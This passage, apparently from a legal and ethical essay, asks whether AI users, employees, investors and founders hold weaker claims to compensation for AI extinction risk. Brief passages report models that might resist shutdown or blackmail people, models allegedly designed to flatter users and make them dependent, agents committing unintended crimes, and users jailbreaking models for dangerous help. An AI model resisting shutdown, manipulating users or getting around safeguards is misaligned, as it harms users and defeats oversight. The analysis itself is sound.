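Shareholders might not need a separate levy. If developers finance the fund out of their profits, their owners already bear the cost. Suppose the developers are together worth $8 trillion, and shareholders bear the $1 trillion cost in proportion to their holdings. Someone with $1,000 in shares would lose $125 and receive $125 from the fund. Someone with $10,000 would lose $1,250 and receive the same $125. Anyone with more than $1,000 in shares would therefore lose more than she received, although her claim was equal to everyone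 else's.

This works only if the developers provide the money. Tran warns that state-backed compensation for harm from AI could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. If governments paid for the fund from general taxes, the farmer would help pay his own compensation. The nuclear system puts more of the cost on the industry. After a serious accident, reactor operators can owe extra insurance premiums, plus a surcharge of up to 5% if claims and legal costs exceed the available cover.

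Taxes on income and profit would largely miss the subscriber, who gains better emails and some free time. A charge on subscriptions could reach her, but not people who use the free version. This is a fairly small problem, because most users' gains are modest compared with a researcher's salary or a large shareholding.

People who refused to take part may still think that equal payments ignore their restraint. The engineer who turned down the same offer gave up $1 million over five years. A 50% levy on the other engineer's extra pay would still leave him $500,000 ahead of her. A 100% levy would close the gap but give her no credit for refusing.

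The fund could pay her a bonus, and she might have the offer letter to prove her case. But very few people could prove that they would have paid for ChatGPT if they hadn't objected to it.

A supporter of equal claims can reply that compensation isn't a reward for good behaviour. A court doesn't award a generous woman more than a selfish one for the same broken leg. This is a good answer to someone who only wants the fund to recognise her virtue, but the engineer might argue that her refusal made everyone safer. If one employee's share of the risk were as large as in the earlier calculation, her refusal could have been worth $800 million to the rest of humanity, assuming the job stayed empty. More likely, the company hired someone almost as good, and the engineer gave up $1 million without making the farmer noticeably safer.

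## Users: do terms of use and everyday use accept the risk?

The subscriber accepted OpenAI's terms of use when she opened her account, and a signed release can cover dangers that the signer never thought of. A developer that relied on the terms would only have to show that they cover extinction, not that she knew anything about it.

### What the terms put on the user

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users accept that answers may be wrong or offensive, that the service may be interrupted, and that they use its output at their "sole risk". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the chatbot Claude, put all use of the service at the user's own risk, including tasks Claude carries out for the user, such as operating software. The American version of the *Terms of Service* (2026) for Google's services offers them without warranties and warns people not to rely on them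 for medical, legal or financial advice. All three companies also cap the damages they would pay.

| Terms | Most the company would pay | Age rule | Who must reimburse the company for other people's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | 13 or the local minimum, with a parent's permission until 18 | Businesses |
| Anthropic | $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater | 18, or older where local law requires | Every user |
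| Google | $200 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Parent's permission below the age for managing an account | Businesses |

OpenAI's terms never mention catastrophe, and neither do the liability clauses in the other two. OpenAI's terms refer to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) only once, in a reassuring statement that the company's mission is to ensure that such AI "benefits all of humanity".

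It would be a very long stretch to apply Anthropic's clause to a catastrophe caused by a later model. A lawyer for Anthropic could argue that the clause is broad enough without the word "catastrophe", since it excludes damages "in any way related to" the services, even if Anthropic was negligent. Subscriptions to Claude help pay for later models, so an accident with one of them is arguably related to the service. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how weak that link could be. California's lawsuit over the attack concerns experimental models that OpenAI was testing when they reached the public internet, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian news report. If a catastrophe began that way, a subscriber's complaint would be about OpenAI's own testing, and she would have the same complaint if she had never opened an account.

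If the caps did apply, a subscriber who pays OpenAI $20 a month could recover at most $240. She would lose 99.76% of a $100,000 claim, which is nearly as harsh as the strict form of the consent view. But the imagined $1 trillion fund would pay only $125 a person, and she would lose none of that. A Claude subscriber paying the same price would lose $5 of it, and someone with a free ChatGPT account would lose $25.

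The caps therefore limit compensation most for people who have paid nothing. Someone who pays OpenAI $200 a month could recover up to $2,400, more than a $20 subscriber could. On the complicity view, she should have the weaker claim of the two, because she gives the company ten times as much money to develop AI. A cap based on fees makes sense when a customer wants a refund for a faulty service, but it has nothing to do with the value of her life.

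Anthropic's reimbursement clause is closer to the complicity view. If a subscriber gives Claude a task that damages the farmer's computer, Anthropic could pay the farmer and then ask her to reimburse it. But she would be paying for what she told Claude to do, not for helping to finance the next model.

### Whether a court would enforce them

All three sets of terms limit liability only as far as the law allows. Google's terms also don't limit liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so its cap wouldn't protect it if its recklessness caused a catastrophe. An exposure claim against a careful developer would be harder to bring under that exception.

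As Simons noted, courts are less willing to enforce releases for services such as medical care. A patient who needs an operation is in no position to bargain over a release. Someone who wants a recipe from a chatbot is in a much better position, but chatbots would be more like medical care if people couldn't work or bank without them. Switching companies wouldn't help much, since Anthropic and Google have liability caps similar to OpenAI's.

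OpenAI also requires users to take most disputes to private arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and it bars class actions. If at least 25 people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days of each other, the arbitrators handle them in batches of up to 50. The drafters presumably had disputes over refunds and bad answers in mind. A billion claims for exposure to AI risk would make at least 20 million batches.

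### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He later discussed suicidal thoughts with it and took his own life at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and helped him plan his death.

In its answer on 25 November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the teenager's death and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong* that it cited its rules on age and self-harm. It also cited a clause in which users promise not to rely on output as a sole source of truth,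 according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The current terms include that promise in the same sentence as the words "sole risk".

This defence is closer to comparative fault than to consent. OpenAI argued that his misuse had caused the harm "in whole or in part", so a court could accept some of the argument and still award damages. The defence also applies only to users who broke a rule, and the subscriber, who writes emails and looks up recipes, uses ChatGPT as OpenAI intends. The clause about relying on output doesn't defeat her claim either, because it concerns people who are harmed by trusting an answer, and a catastrophe would kill her whether she trusted ChatGPT or not.

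The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". If he is right, the misuse defence is weak even against some users who break the rules, because the product drew them into breaking them.

The courts have mostly dealt with procedure since then. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raine case. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the families argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their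 Fight to a San Francisco* still described OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question. No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence.

### A user and a bystander

Two other lawsuits are closer to the case of the subscriber and the farmer. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who used ChatGPT, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions that led him to kill her, including the belief that she was spying on him.

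OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the son's case because the mother's was already before a state court. The judge refused in April 2026, as Legal Newsline reports in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot's design caused her death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused his. He didn't decide whose claim is stronger. If the son's estate recovers less, the obvious reason would be that he killed someone, not that he had an account.

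Bystanders can also have a harder time in court than users. In February 2026, a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a school. Survivors, victims' relatives and public bodies filed 41 lawsuits, arguing that OpenAI should have warned the police after its safety system flagged the killer's account. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that the law protects chatbot conversations as free speech, that it had no duty to warn, and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

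None of those arguments depends on the victims' families having accepted the terms of use. But the argument about duty is aimed at people who aren't the company's customers. The subscriber has a contract with OpenAI and can say that the company owed her some care as a customer, whereas the farmer would first have to show that it owed him anything. In this respect, taking part might make a legal claim stronger.

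### What users could have known

In *Risks Not Assumed*, a student note in the UC Davis law review, Chamberlain (2026) argues that AI developers should not be allowed to use assumption of risk as a defence at all. Many people are not fully aware of the harms that AI can cause, and Chamberlain argues that these harms fall outside the defence's purposes and established limits. Allowing it would let developers escape liability and leave victims with nothing. Developers could still limit their liability in other ways, and Chamberlain doesn't want them to stop developing AI.

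The point about awareness holds for now, but if people haven't accepted the risk because AI is new to them, the defence could apply once they know it better, as the researcher already does. The worry about victims is mainly that a developer would keep the money. It has less force against a fixed fund, which would pass the subscriber's share to other people at risk.

Developers' own publicity also makes it harder to say that users knew the risk. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the suits that eight states filed on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed, without basis, that harmful products were safe. They mostly cite everyday harms, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide, but also AI agents that commit computer crimes the user did not intend. They further allege that OpenAI designed some models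 to flatter users and make them dependent.

These are allegations, and OpenAI's chief executive has publicly warned about the end of the world. Still, a company that tells customers its product is safe can't easily argue that they accepted the danger. A subscriber who heard both messages could reasonably have believed the assurance that came with the product. If the states are right about dependency, some heavy users also chose their long hours online less freely than it appears.

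### If a developer asked plainly

OpenAI could make sure every subscriber knew what she was waiving by showing her a separate page that she couldn't skip. The page might say that advanced AI could kill everyone, that she may be owed compensation for this risk, and that she must give up that compensation to use ChatGPT. If she understood the page and clicked "agree", she would really have waived her compensation, even though cancelling would leave her in the same danger.

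Giving up her claim in return for using the chatbot might even be a good bargain. In the earlier example, the chatbot was worth $300 a year more to her than she paid for it. If her claim is worth $125 in practice, she would come out ahead within six months. If the fund later pays $12,500, that would take almost 42 years. She would have to decide before anyone knew how large the windfall was, and the company asking her would know much more than she did about its own prospects.

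It also matters who gets the money that users give up. A developer that kept it would have a strong reason to show the waiver to as many people as possible, and its rivals would have the same reason to copy it. A waiver that benefits the farmer, through a fixed fund, is much easier to defend than one that benefits OpenAI. Waivers also become harder to defend as the stakes rise. If payments from the windfall were people's only income, a click made years earlier would be a poor reason to deny someone those payments.

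No developer asks users for anything like this today, so the strongest view about the ordinary paying subscriber is that she hasn't consented to this risk. Complicity gives some reason to reduce her claim, but how much depends on users' collective share of responsibility, and she would lose her whole claim only if that share reached 15%.

### People who hardly chose to take part

Casual users have made an even weaker choice. Google admits at the start of its terms that "it's tempting to skip" them, yet they bind anyone who uses a Google service, even without signing in. These services include Search, and also Maps when it is embedded in other companies' websites. Someone who has never paid Google but checks a Google map on a restaurant's website has, on paper, accepted a $200 cap on what the company could owe her. Google also uses AI to block spam, so people can benefit from AI without deciding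 to use it.

The spam filter example is a problem for anyone who treats the terms as consent, even though a spam filter isn't frontier AI. Many real farmers have looked at an online map. If accepting the terms weakens a claim, these farmers lose part of theirs, and hardly anyone in a country with internet access would receive the larger payment. A fund would do better to ignore casual use, because casual users haven't agreed to anything about catastrophe and their contribution to it is too small to be worth measuring.

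An office worker who has to use ChatGPT may not have accepted any terms herself. OpenAI provides ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for organisations, under business terms instead of its consumer terms. Google similarly requires an authorised representative to accept its terms for an organisation. In these cases the employer made the agreement, and it can hardly have given up the worker's claim to compensation for a threat to her life.

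The boundary between private and work use can also move. If she opened a personal ChatGPT account with her work email address, OpenAI may add it to her employer's business account after giving notice. It would be odd if this changed her claim, since her use and the danger she faces stay the same. In her case, the most convincing view is that taking part makes no difference. If anyone should answer for her use, it is her employer, which made the decision and probably gained more from it.

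Children have the strongest case for equal treatment. OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, while Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. A mother who lets her daughter use a chatbot for homework hasn't agreed that her daughter should get less compensation than other children if their lives turn out to have been at stake. It would be absurd to say that the developers owe the girl in Azerbaijan less once she turns 13, gets a phone and asks ChatGPT about fractions.

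OpenAI's complaint that Adam Raine was under age weakens any argument that he consented to the risk. If he wasn't allowed to accept the terms, it is hard to see how he could have agreed to the sentence about "sole risk". The company can still say that he broke its rules, since a rule can exclude someone without their agreement. But the eight states also accuse OpenAI of failing to check properly whether its users are children. If they are right, OpenAI has less reason to complain that a child used its product.

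### Users who defeat the safeguards

All three companies forbid users to get around their safety measures. Google specifically forbids "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into doing something its developer has tried to prevent. The complicity view is strongest against a user who jailbreaks a model to get help making a deadly virus. He knows what he is doing, he adds to everyone's danger, and he may be breaking the law, so a court might refuse to help him at all.

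It takes very little danger to cancel his claim. Suppose his attempt has a one in a trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $10 million per life, the risk he imposes is worth

10⁻¹² × 8 billion × $10 million = $80,000,

which leaves $20,000 of his $100,000 claim. If the chance is one in a million, he has imposed a risk worth $80 billion. He still hasn't consented to the risk that developers impose on him, but the farmer could fairly ask the fund to pay its other claimants first.

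Most jailbreaks are nothing like this. Someone who tricks a chatbot into writing a rude poem has broken the same rule but endangered nobody. Google exempts people in its safety testing programmes. They use the same tricks to find weaknesses before someone dangerous does, and their work may reduce the total risk. Adam's parents say he easily bypassed ChatGPT's warnings, but he was a danger to himself, not to the farmer. A fund would therefore have to look at what the person was trying to do, because it could infer very little about that from the broken rule.

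The evidence would come mainly from the developers, who can see which accounts their systems flag. OpenAI's system flagged the Tumbler Ridge killer's account for conversations about armed violence, and the company closed it in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. But such a flag could also catch a crime novelist or a frightened teenager. If a developer could reduce what it owed by reporting its customers, it would have a reason to flag too many of them. Any money withheld from a user should therefore go to the other claimants.

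## Employees: does knowledge or high pay settle the claim?

The subscriber can plausibly say that she never took the warnings about AI seriously, but the researcher can't. The developer that employs the researcher may also pay her more in a year than the farmer will earn in his life. It could therefore argue that she accepted the danger by staying once she understood it, or that her pay already compensates her for it.

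### What employees know

Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon.

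At $10 million per life, a 10% risk would make an exposure claim worth $1 million, ten times the figure used so far. But the farmer's claim would grow by the same amount, because Hubinger was estimating the risk to everyone. He also said current models don't threaten extinction, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

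Many of Coxon's colleagues had already given a milder public warning. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace it. They wanted to be able to slow AI development, but did not call for an immediate pause. They also disagreed among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes one signatory from Google who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

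The signatories take loss of control seriously, but their statement doesn't mention extinction, so it is weaker evidence that they expect to die. Knowledge also varies between companies. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes, while many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" them. A compensation fund couldn't tell what an employee believed from their payslip.

Employees who sign a letter asking for stronger AI safety measures may understand the danger well without having accepted it. Simons would consider keeping the consent defence for a passenger who urges the driver to speed, but not for one who merely tolerates the speeding. Most signatories presumably resemble the second passenger.

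### Workers who stayed in dangerous jobs

Nicholas Farwell drove engines for the Boston and Worcester Rail Road for two dollars a day. In 1837 an accident threw him to the ground, and a railway car's wheels crushed his right hand, as Friedman describes in *Work Accidents*. Farwell blamed other employees' carelessness and sued for $10,000, about 16 years' pay if he worked six days a week.

The highest court in Massachusetts rejected Nicholas Farwell's claim in 1842. In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation*, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw wrote that a worker takes on the "natural and ordinary risks" of a job and that, "in legal presumption, the compensation is adjusted accordingly". Farwell earned more than other railway workers, and Shaw treated the difference as payment for the danger, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History*. Courts in England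 and New York soon adopted the same rule.

Shaw also thought the rule would make railways safer, because workers who couldn't sue would watch one another, report carelessness, and leave if the company did nothing about it. Coxon did much the same when he resigned and warned the public, but he is in as much danger from AI as before.

In *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co* (1900), the same court went further and ruled against a man who painted hatchets and hung them on a rack to dry. His employer had installed new racks, and he complained to the superintendent that hatchets were more likely to fall from them. One later fell and injured him. Holmes was willing to assume that the racks were dangerous. But the painter could accept them or leave, and the court held that he assumed the risk by staying, as LexPlug's page on the case explains.

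Even this harsh rule doesn't fit the researcher well. The painter could have escaped the hatchets by finding another job, but the researcher can't escape extinction by changing jobs. Her employer has also responded differently from the painter's. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the staff letter, so the companies can hardly treat signing it as agreement to the danger.

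The hatchet case also illustrates a bad incentive. The painter's complaint helped prove that he understood the danger, so he might have done better to keep quiet. If a fund paid less to employees who had shown that they knew about AI risk, the 1,171 signatories would be the easiest to identify, while colleagues who had said nothing would keep their full claims. That would give AI developers' staff a financial reason to stay silent, which few people worried about AI would want.

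English law had already become more favourable to workers. In *Smith v Baker & Sons* (1891), a man was drilling rock beneath a crane that was moving stones, and one fell on him. He knew about the danger, but the House of Lords held that he hadn't consented to his employer's negligence just by continuing to work. The US Congress didn't abolish the defence for railway workers injured by their employer's negligence until 1939, almost a century after Farwell lost.

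By then, most American states had replaced lawsuits over workplace injuries with workers' compensation, which gives an injured worker medical care and part of her lost wages without requiring her to prove that anyone was at fault. She usually gives up the right to sue her employer. The researcher's knowledge of the danger would not normally matter. But the injury has to come from the job, and courts traditionally asked whether the work had exposed her to more danger than the general public faced. Extinction would probably fail that test because it threatens everyone. A public fund therefore can't exclude her on the ground that workers' compensation will pay. American nuclear liability rules exclude many workers at a reactor site for that reason.

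The defence survives in a narrow form. In *ICI Ltd v Shatwell* (1965), two brothers who worked with explosives agreed to test detonators without taking shelter, although they knew their employer required it. An explosion injured them both. The House of Lords held that the company wasn't liable to one brother for the other's carelessness, because the brothers had chosen to take the risk together and the company itself had done nothing wrong.

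Two researchers who secretly switched off a safety check to finish an experiment sooner would be in a similar position. If the experiment injured them, they could hardly blame an employer that had trained them, monitored them and forbidden what they did. But an ordinary researcher builds the models her company has asked her to build, so the company can't say she created the danger on her own initiative.

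### Whether wages already pay for the risk

Shaw presumed that dangerous jobs pay more. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential, and the idea goes back at least to Adam Smith, who argued in 1776 that wages vary with how hard or unpleasant the work is. If two jobs are otherwise equally attractive, people will take the more dangerous one only if it pays more.

Let *r*₁ be a worker's chance of death if he takes a job, *r*₀ his chance if he refuses it, and *V* the value he places on his life. The smallest premium he should accept is

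(*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *V*.

Suppose a builder can work on roofs or indoors, and roofing adds 0.05 percentage points to his chance of dying each year. If his life is valued at $10 million, he should want at least $5,000 more a year to work on roofs.

Economists have looked for this premium by comparing the pay of similar workers in jobs with different death rates. Many American studies find one, and the $10 million that government agencies use as the value of a life rests largely on such estimates. But people who can earn more also tend to choose safer work, which hides some of the premium, and some studies find little or no premium for non-union workers. The theory also assumes that workers know about the danger and have other jobs to choose from. Shaw's rule didn't depend on such evidence, because he presumed that pay had adjusted to the danger.

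The researcher meets these conditions far better than most workers. She understands the danger, and rival companies would probably hire her. If employers paid a premium for the risk of extinction, she should be among the first to get it. But she gets almost nothing under the formula, because it counts only the risk she adds, which the table again assumes is one ten-thousandth of the total.

| Choice | Risk if she takes the job | Risk if she refuses | Premium for added risk |
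|---|---|---|---|
| Roofing instead of indoor work | 0.05% | 0% | $5,000 |
| Frontier research, total AI risk of 1% | 1% | 0.9999% | $10 |
| Frontier research, total AI risk of 10% | 10% | 9.999% | $100 |

The roofing figures leave out dangers that both building jobs share. The AI figures cover the whole period of risk, so even the $100 is not an annual payment.

A high salary does not necessarily include money for the danger. In the earlier example, the engineer who joined a frontier developer earned $200,000 a year more than the one who refused. If the extra pay were for the risk of extinction, the engineer who refused should receive it too, because she faces almost the same risk, but neither her employer nor his pays her anything for it.

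The job might still pay extra for a different reason. A researcher who believes her work endangers billions of people may want more money to do it, just as a lorry driver might charge more to carry a badly secured load. That money would compensate the driver for a troubled conscience or the chance of prosecution, but it wouldn't compensate the other people on the road. If anything, it would strengthen their case against him, since he took money to endanger them.

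The pay premium could also be negative. Someone who thinks she can make AI safer, or who finds the work fascinating, may accept less than she could earn at an investment bank. Her lower pay would be an odd reason to give her a larger exposure claim.

### What the pay buys

The pay is high. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reports an average of about $1.5 million in stock across roughly 4,000 employees, 15 times the $100,000 claim. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports similarly high figures in Britain, where 110 staff cost the company £258 million.

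Companies reportedly pay this much because they are competing for a small number of people, not to compensate them for a risk of death. Meta offered some senior researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and more than 20 OpenAI employees left for Meta. OpenAI then gave some of its research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, a few of them worth millions. Meta's offers made the people who received them more expensive to keep, but didn't make extinction more likely for them than for anyone else.

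Much of the pay also rewards people for staying. At Anthropic, most employees earn their restricted stock units, a promise of future shares, over four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have earned any of his stock. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, although he still owns equity in OpenAI.

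Some pay does cover dangers that come with the job. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic spent $2.75 million in 2025 on personal security for Amodei, its chief executive. Running a famous AI company makes him a target, and he would presumably need less security in another job. That spending fits the theory of wage differentials well, but it is irrelevant to whether anyone has paid him for the risk of extinction.

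A researcher earns her salary by doing research, so her employer can't count the same money again as payment for putting her life at risk. A developer could object that someone who receives $1.5 million in stock has plenty of money to cover a $100,000 claim, whatever the company was paying for. But if a plumber charges a rich client $5,000 to repair a bathroom, and the client then drives over his foot, the client still owes him compensation for the injury, however generous the fee was.

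The developer could pay the researcher $5,000 a year on top of her normal salary and state clearly that the money was for exposure to catastrophic risk. After 20 years, she would have received the full $100,000. Relabelling $5,000 of her existing salary would not compensate her, because she would receive no extra money.

Equity strengthens the developer's case. If people at risk, like the girl in Azerbaijan, are involuntary investors, they should share in the profits, and the researcher already does through her equity. Her shares, like a promised payment from the windfall, are worth a great deal if AI goes well and nothing if it kills everyone.

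Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting what their holders would have to pay for the shares, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That would average $18.5 million for each of the 5,300 people who worked there three months later. However, early staff probably hold far more than recent recruits, and about half the value had not yet vested.

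Even so, an employee's shares are payment for her work. Someone who lends money to a restaurant and also cooks there can expect both interest and wages. If an employee's life is an investment in the venture, she can likewise ask for a return on it in addition to her pay.

If the compensation fund is short of money, an employee's gains from AI are a reason to tax everyone who gained from it, rather than to reduce only employees' compensation. A San Francisco landlord whose rents rose because AI companies were hiring has also done well out of AI.

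### Founders and executives

The people at the top differ from other employees because they make the decisions. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that any four of them can decide how to use it. Each founder also plans to sell about $250 million of stock when the company goes public, at an assumed price of $74 a share, and an exposure claim of $100,000 would be 0.04% of that amount.

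A better reason than money to reject a founder's claim against his own company is that he helped make the decisions that created the danger. That objection doesn't apply to a claim against a rival, since OpenAI endangers Anthropic's founders without their consent. But Anthropic endangers OpenAI's leaders too, so on Fletcher's account of reciprocal risks the claims would roughly cancel out.

A founder might answer that he had little choice. *Pacing the Frontier* says that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down by itself. If that is true, he may be less blameworthy, but that doesn't entitle him to compensation. In Fletcher's example of the ship that damaged a dock during a storm, the shipowner had to pay even though the captain had acted sensibly.

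Executives don't always have this much control. Anthropic's chief financial officer isn't among the founders who share the controlling vote. He received $720,250 in 2025, compared with nearly $18 million for Amodei, but in 2024 he received options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each, which would be worth about $1 billion at a share price of $74. A fund that judged him by his 2025 pay would greatly underestimate his gains, and it would still have to determine how much he had influenced decisions about risk.

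### Researchers who make models more capable

The danger a capability researcher creates for others weakens her claim. The earlier calculation showed that being responsible for even a small share of that danger could mean she owes more compensation than she is owed. Her knowledge makes her more responsible for helping to impose the risk on the farmer, though it doesn't show that she accepted the risk to herself.

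But avoiding the subject doesn't protect a researcher's claim. Lepora and Goodin also count culpably ignorant people as complicit, and someone who trains frontier models for a living has good reason to find out what her colleagues are afraid of.

Coxon is a hard case. He helped make models more capable for three years, and resigning didn't erase that contribution. But he stopped adding to it, gave up his unvested Anthropic stock, and warned a very large audience. If his warning made safety rules even slightly more likely, he may have reduced the danger by more than he increased it. Nobody can measure this, and a fund that tried to reward every useful resignation would soon receive a great many claims. It could more easily stop counting a person's contribution on the day he left.

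His motives are mixed, which is probably common. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to RMF24's Polish news report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. By his account, people at Anthropic think no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Some of them may be right that their company is safer than its rivals. But they are still taking part in the race to build AI, and the people exposed to the risk may doubt that these employees are there to protect them.

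### Safety researchers as rescuers

Safety researchers have a better argument because they can compare themselves to rescuers. In *Wagner v. International Railway Co.* (1921), a man fell from a moving train. His cousin went to look for him in the dark, fell from a bridge and was hurt. The railway argued that the cousin had chosen to put himself in danger. Judge Cardozo rejected that argument because "danger invites rescue". A company that carelessly endangers one person should expect someone else to try to save him.

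Under this rescue doctrine, people can recover damages even if they knowingly entered a dangerous situation, as long as they reasonably believed someone needed help and took reasonable care. Hubinger thinks there is a better than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and he works on preventing it, so his estimate would count in his favour. A rescuer doesn't have to be confident of success, so his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet wouldn't defeat his claim.

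The analogy is imperfect because the rescuer in *Wagner* could have stayed on the train, while a safety researcher was already in danger before she took the job. She therefore hardly needs the rescue doctrine to show that she didn't accept the risk. The doctrine helps her more against the charge of complicity, because it gives her an honourable reason for joining the company.

An employee's claim is more complicated if she is paid to reduce AI risk. Many American courts don't let professional firefighters sue the person whose carelessness started a fire, partly because the public already pays them to deal with fires. AI safety work can also be well paid. OpenAI advertised a job leading its preparation for severe AI risks at $555,000 a year plus equity. But the person who started a fire usually doesn't pay the firefighters, whereas an AI developer pays its safety employee to reduce a danger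 it creates itself. In doing so, the developer meets part of its own responsibility, and it would be strange if this also reduced what it owed her.

The more serious objection is that safety work helps the company. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, and a strong safety team attracts people like Coxon, who then work on making models more capable. Suppose a company would release three models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its safety team cuts the risk to 0.75% per model, but this makes the company confident enough to release four. The total risk is about 3% either way. If the company released five, the safety team's work would have increased the total risk.

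Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between teams. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities and can stop a release looks much more like a rescuer than one who makes a chatbot more polite. The law's test of reasonable care is useful because it depends on what the rescuer could sensibly have believed at the time. A safety researcher who had good reason to think her work would reduce the total risk should keep her full claim, even if her employer later used her results to develop AI faster.

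### Support staff and outsourced data workers

OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock per employee is a poor guide to what cleaners, cooks and receptionists receive. If a tenth of its 4,000 employees received half of the stock, they would average $7.5 million and the rest about $833,000. Some of the rest could still receive nothing, and cleaners often work for an outside contractor.

A receptionist's job at a frontier developer is no reason to reduce her exposure claim, even if she overhears a lot about human extinction at work. She has no say over which models the company trains, and her work adds so little to the danger that a fund would waste money trying to measure it.

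Outsourced data workers are harder to classify. They write example answers, rate what chatbots produce and remove disturbing material, so the models depend on their work more directly than on a receptionist's. A capability researcher also depends on their work but can see what the model is for, whereas a data worker may know only how many answers she has to rate and by when. The contractor may not tell her which company will use them.

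Some of these workers also face a danger from the job itself. Someone who spends her days reading descriptions of violence may become ill, which she could have avoided by doing other work. If her employer pays extra for such material, that might cover part of the harm, just as the roofer's $5,000 covers the chance of a fall. It wouldn't cover the risk of extinction, which she would face even if she had never rated an answer. Unless she also has shares or some influence over the models, her claim should be as large as the farmer's.

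## Investors: does buying or holding shares accept the risk?

People who buy Anthropic's shares have received a plainer written warning than its customers have. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public, the company told buyers that advanced AI might threaten humanity. A developer could argue that anyone who bought shares after that accepted the risk to their life as well as their money.

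### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or turned it into a weapon. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the passage and reports that the 335-page filing has 93 pages of risks. SpaceX's prospectus had 38 pages of them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned that models might "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to stay in operation.

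A reader could still take these warnings for a list of business problems and not realize that she might die. Companies that go public routinely describe many risks, and according to a close reading on the blog thezvi, Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Several of the warnings end with the effect on the company. For example, Anthropic wrote that a serious accident with any developer's AI could bring a public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business".

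Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The offering consisted of about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal. Up to 20% of them were for retail investors, or individuals buying for themselves, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). At that limit, individuals would have bought about 196 million shares for about $16.3 billion, all after the warning.

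### Lost money and danger to life

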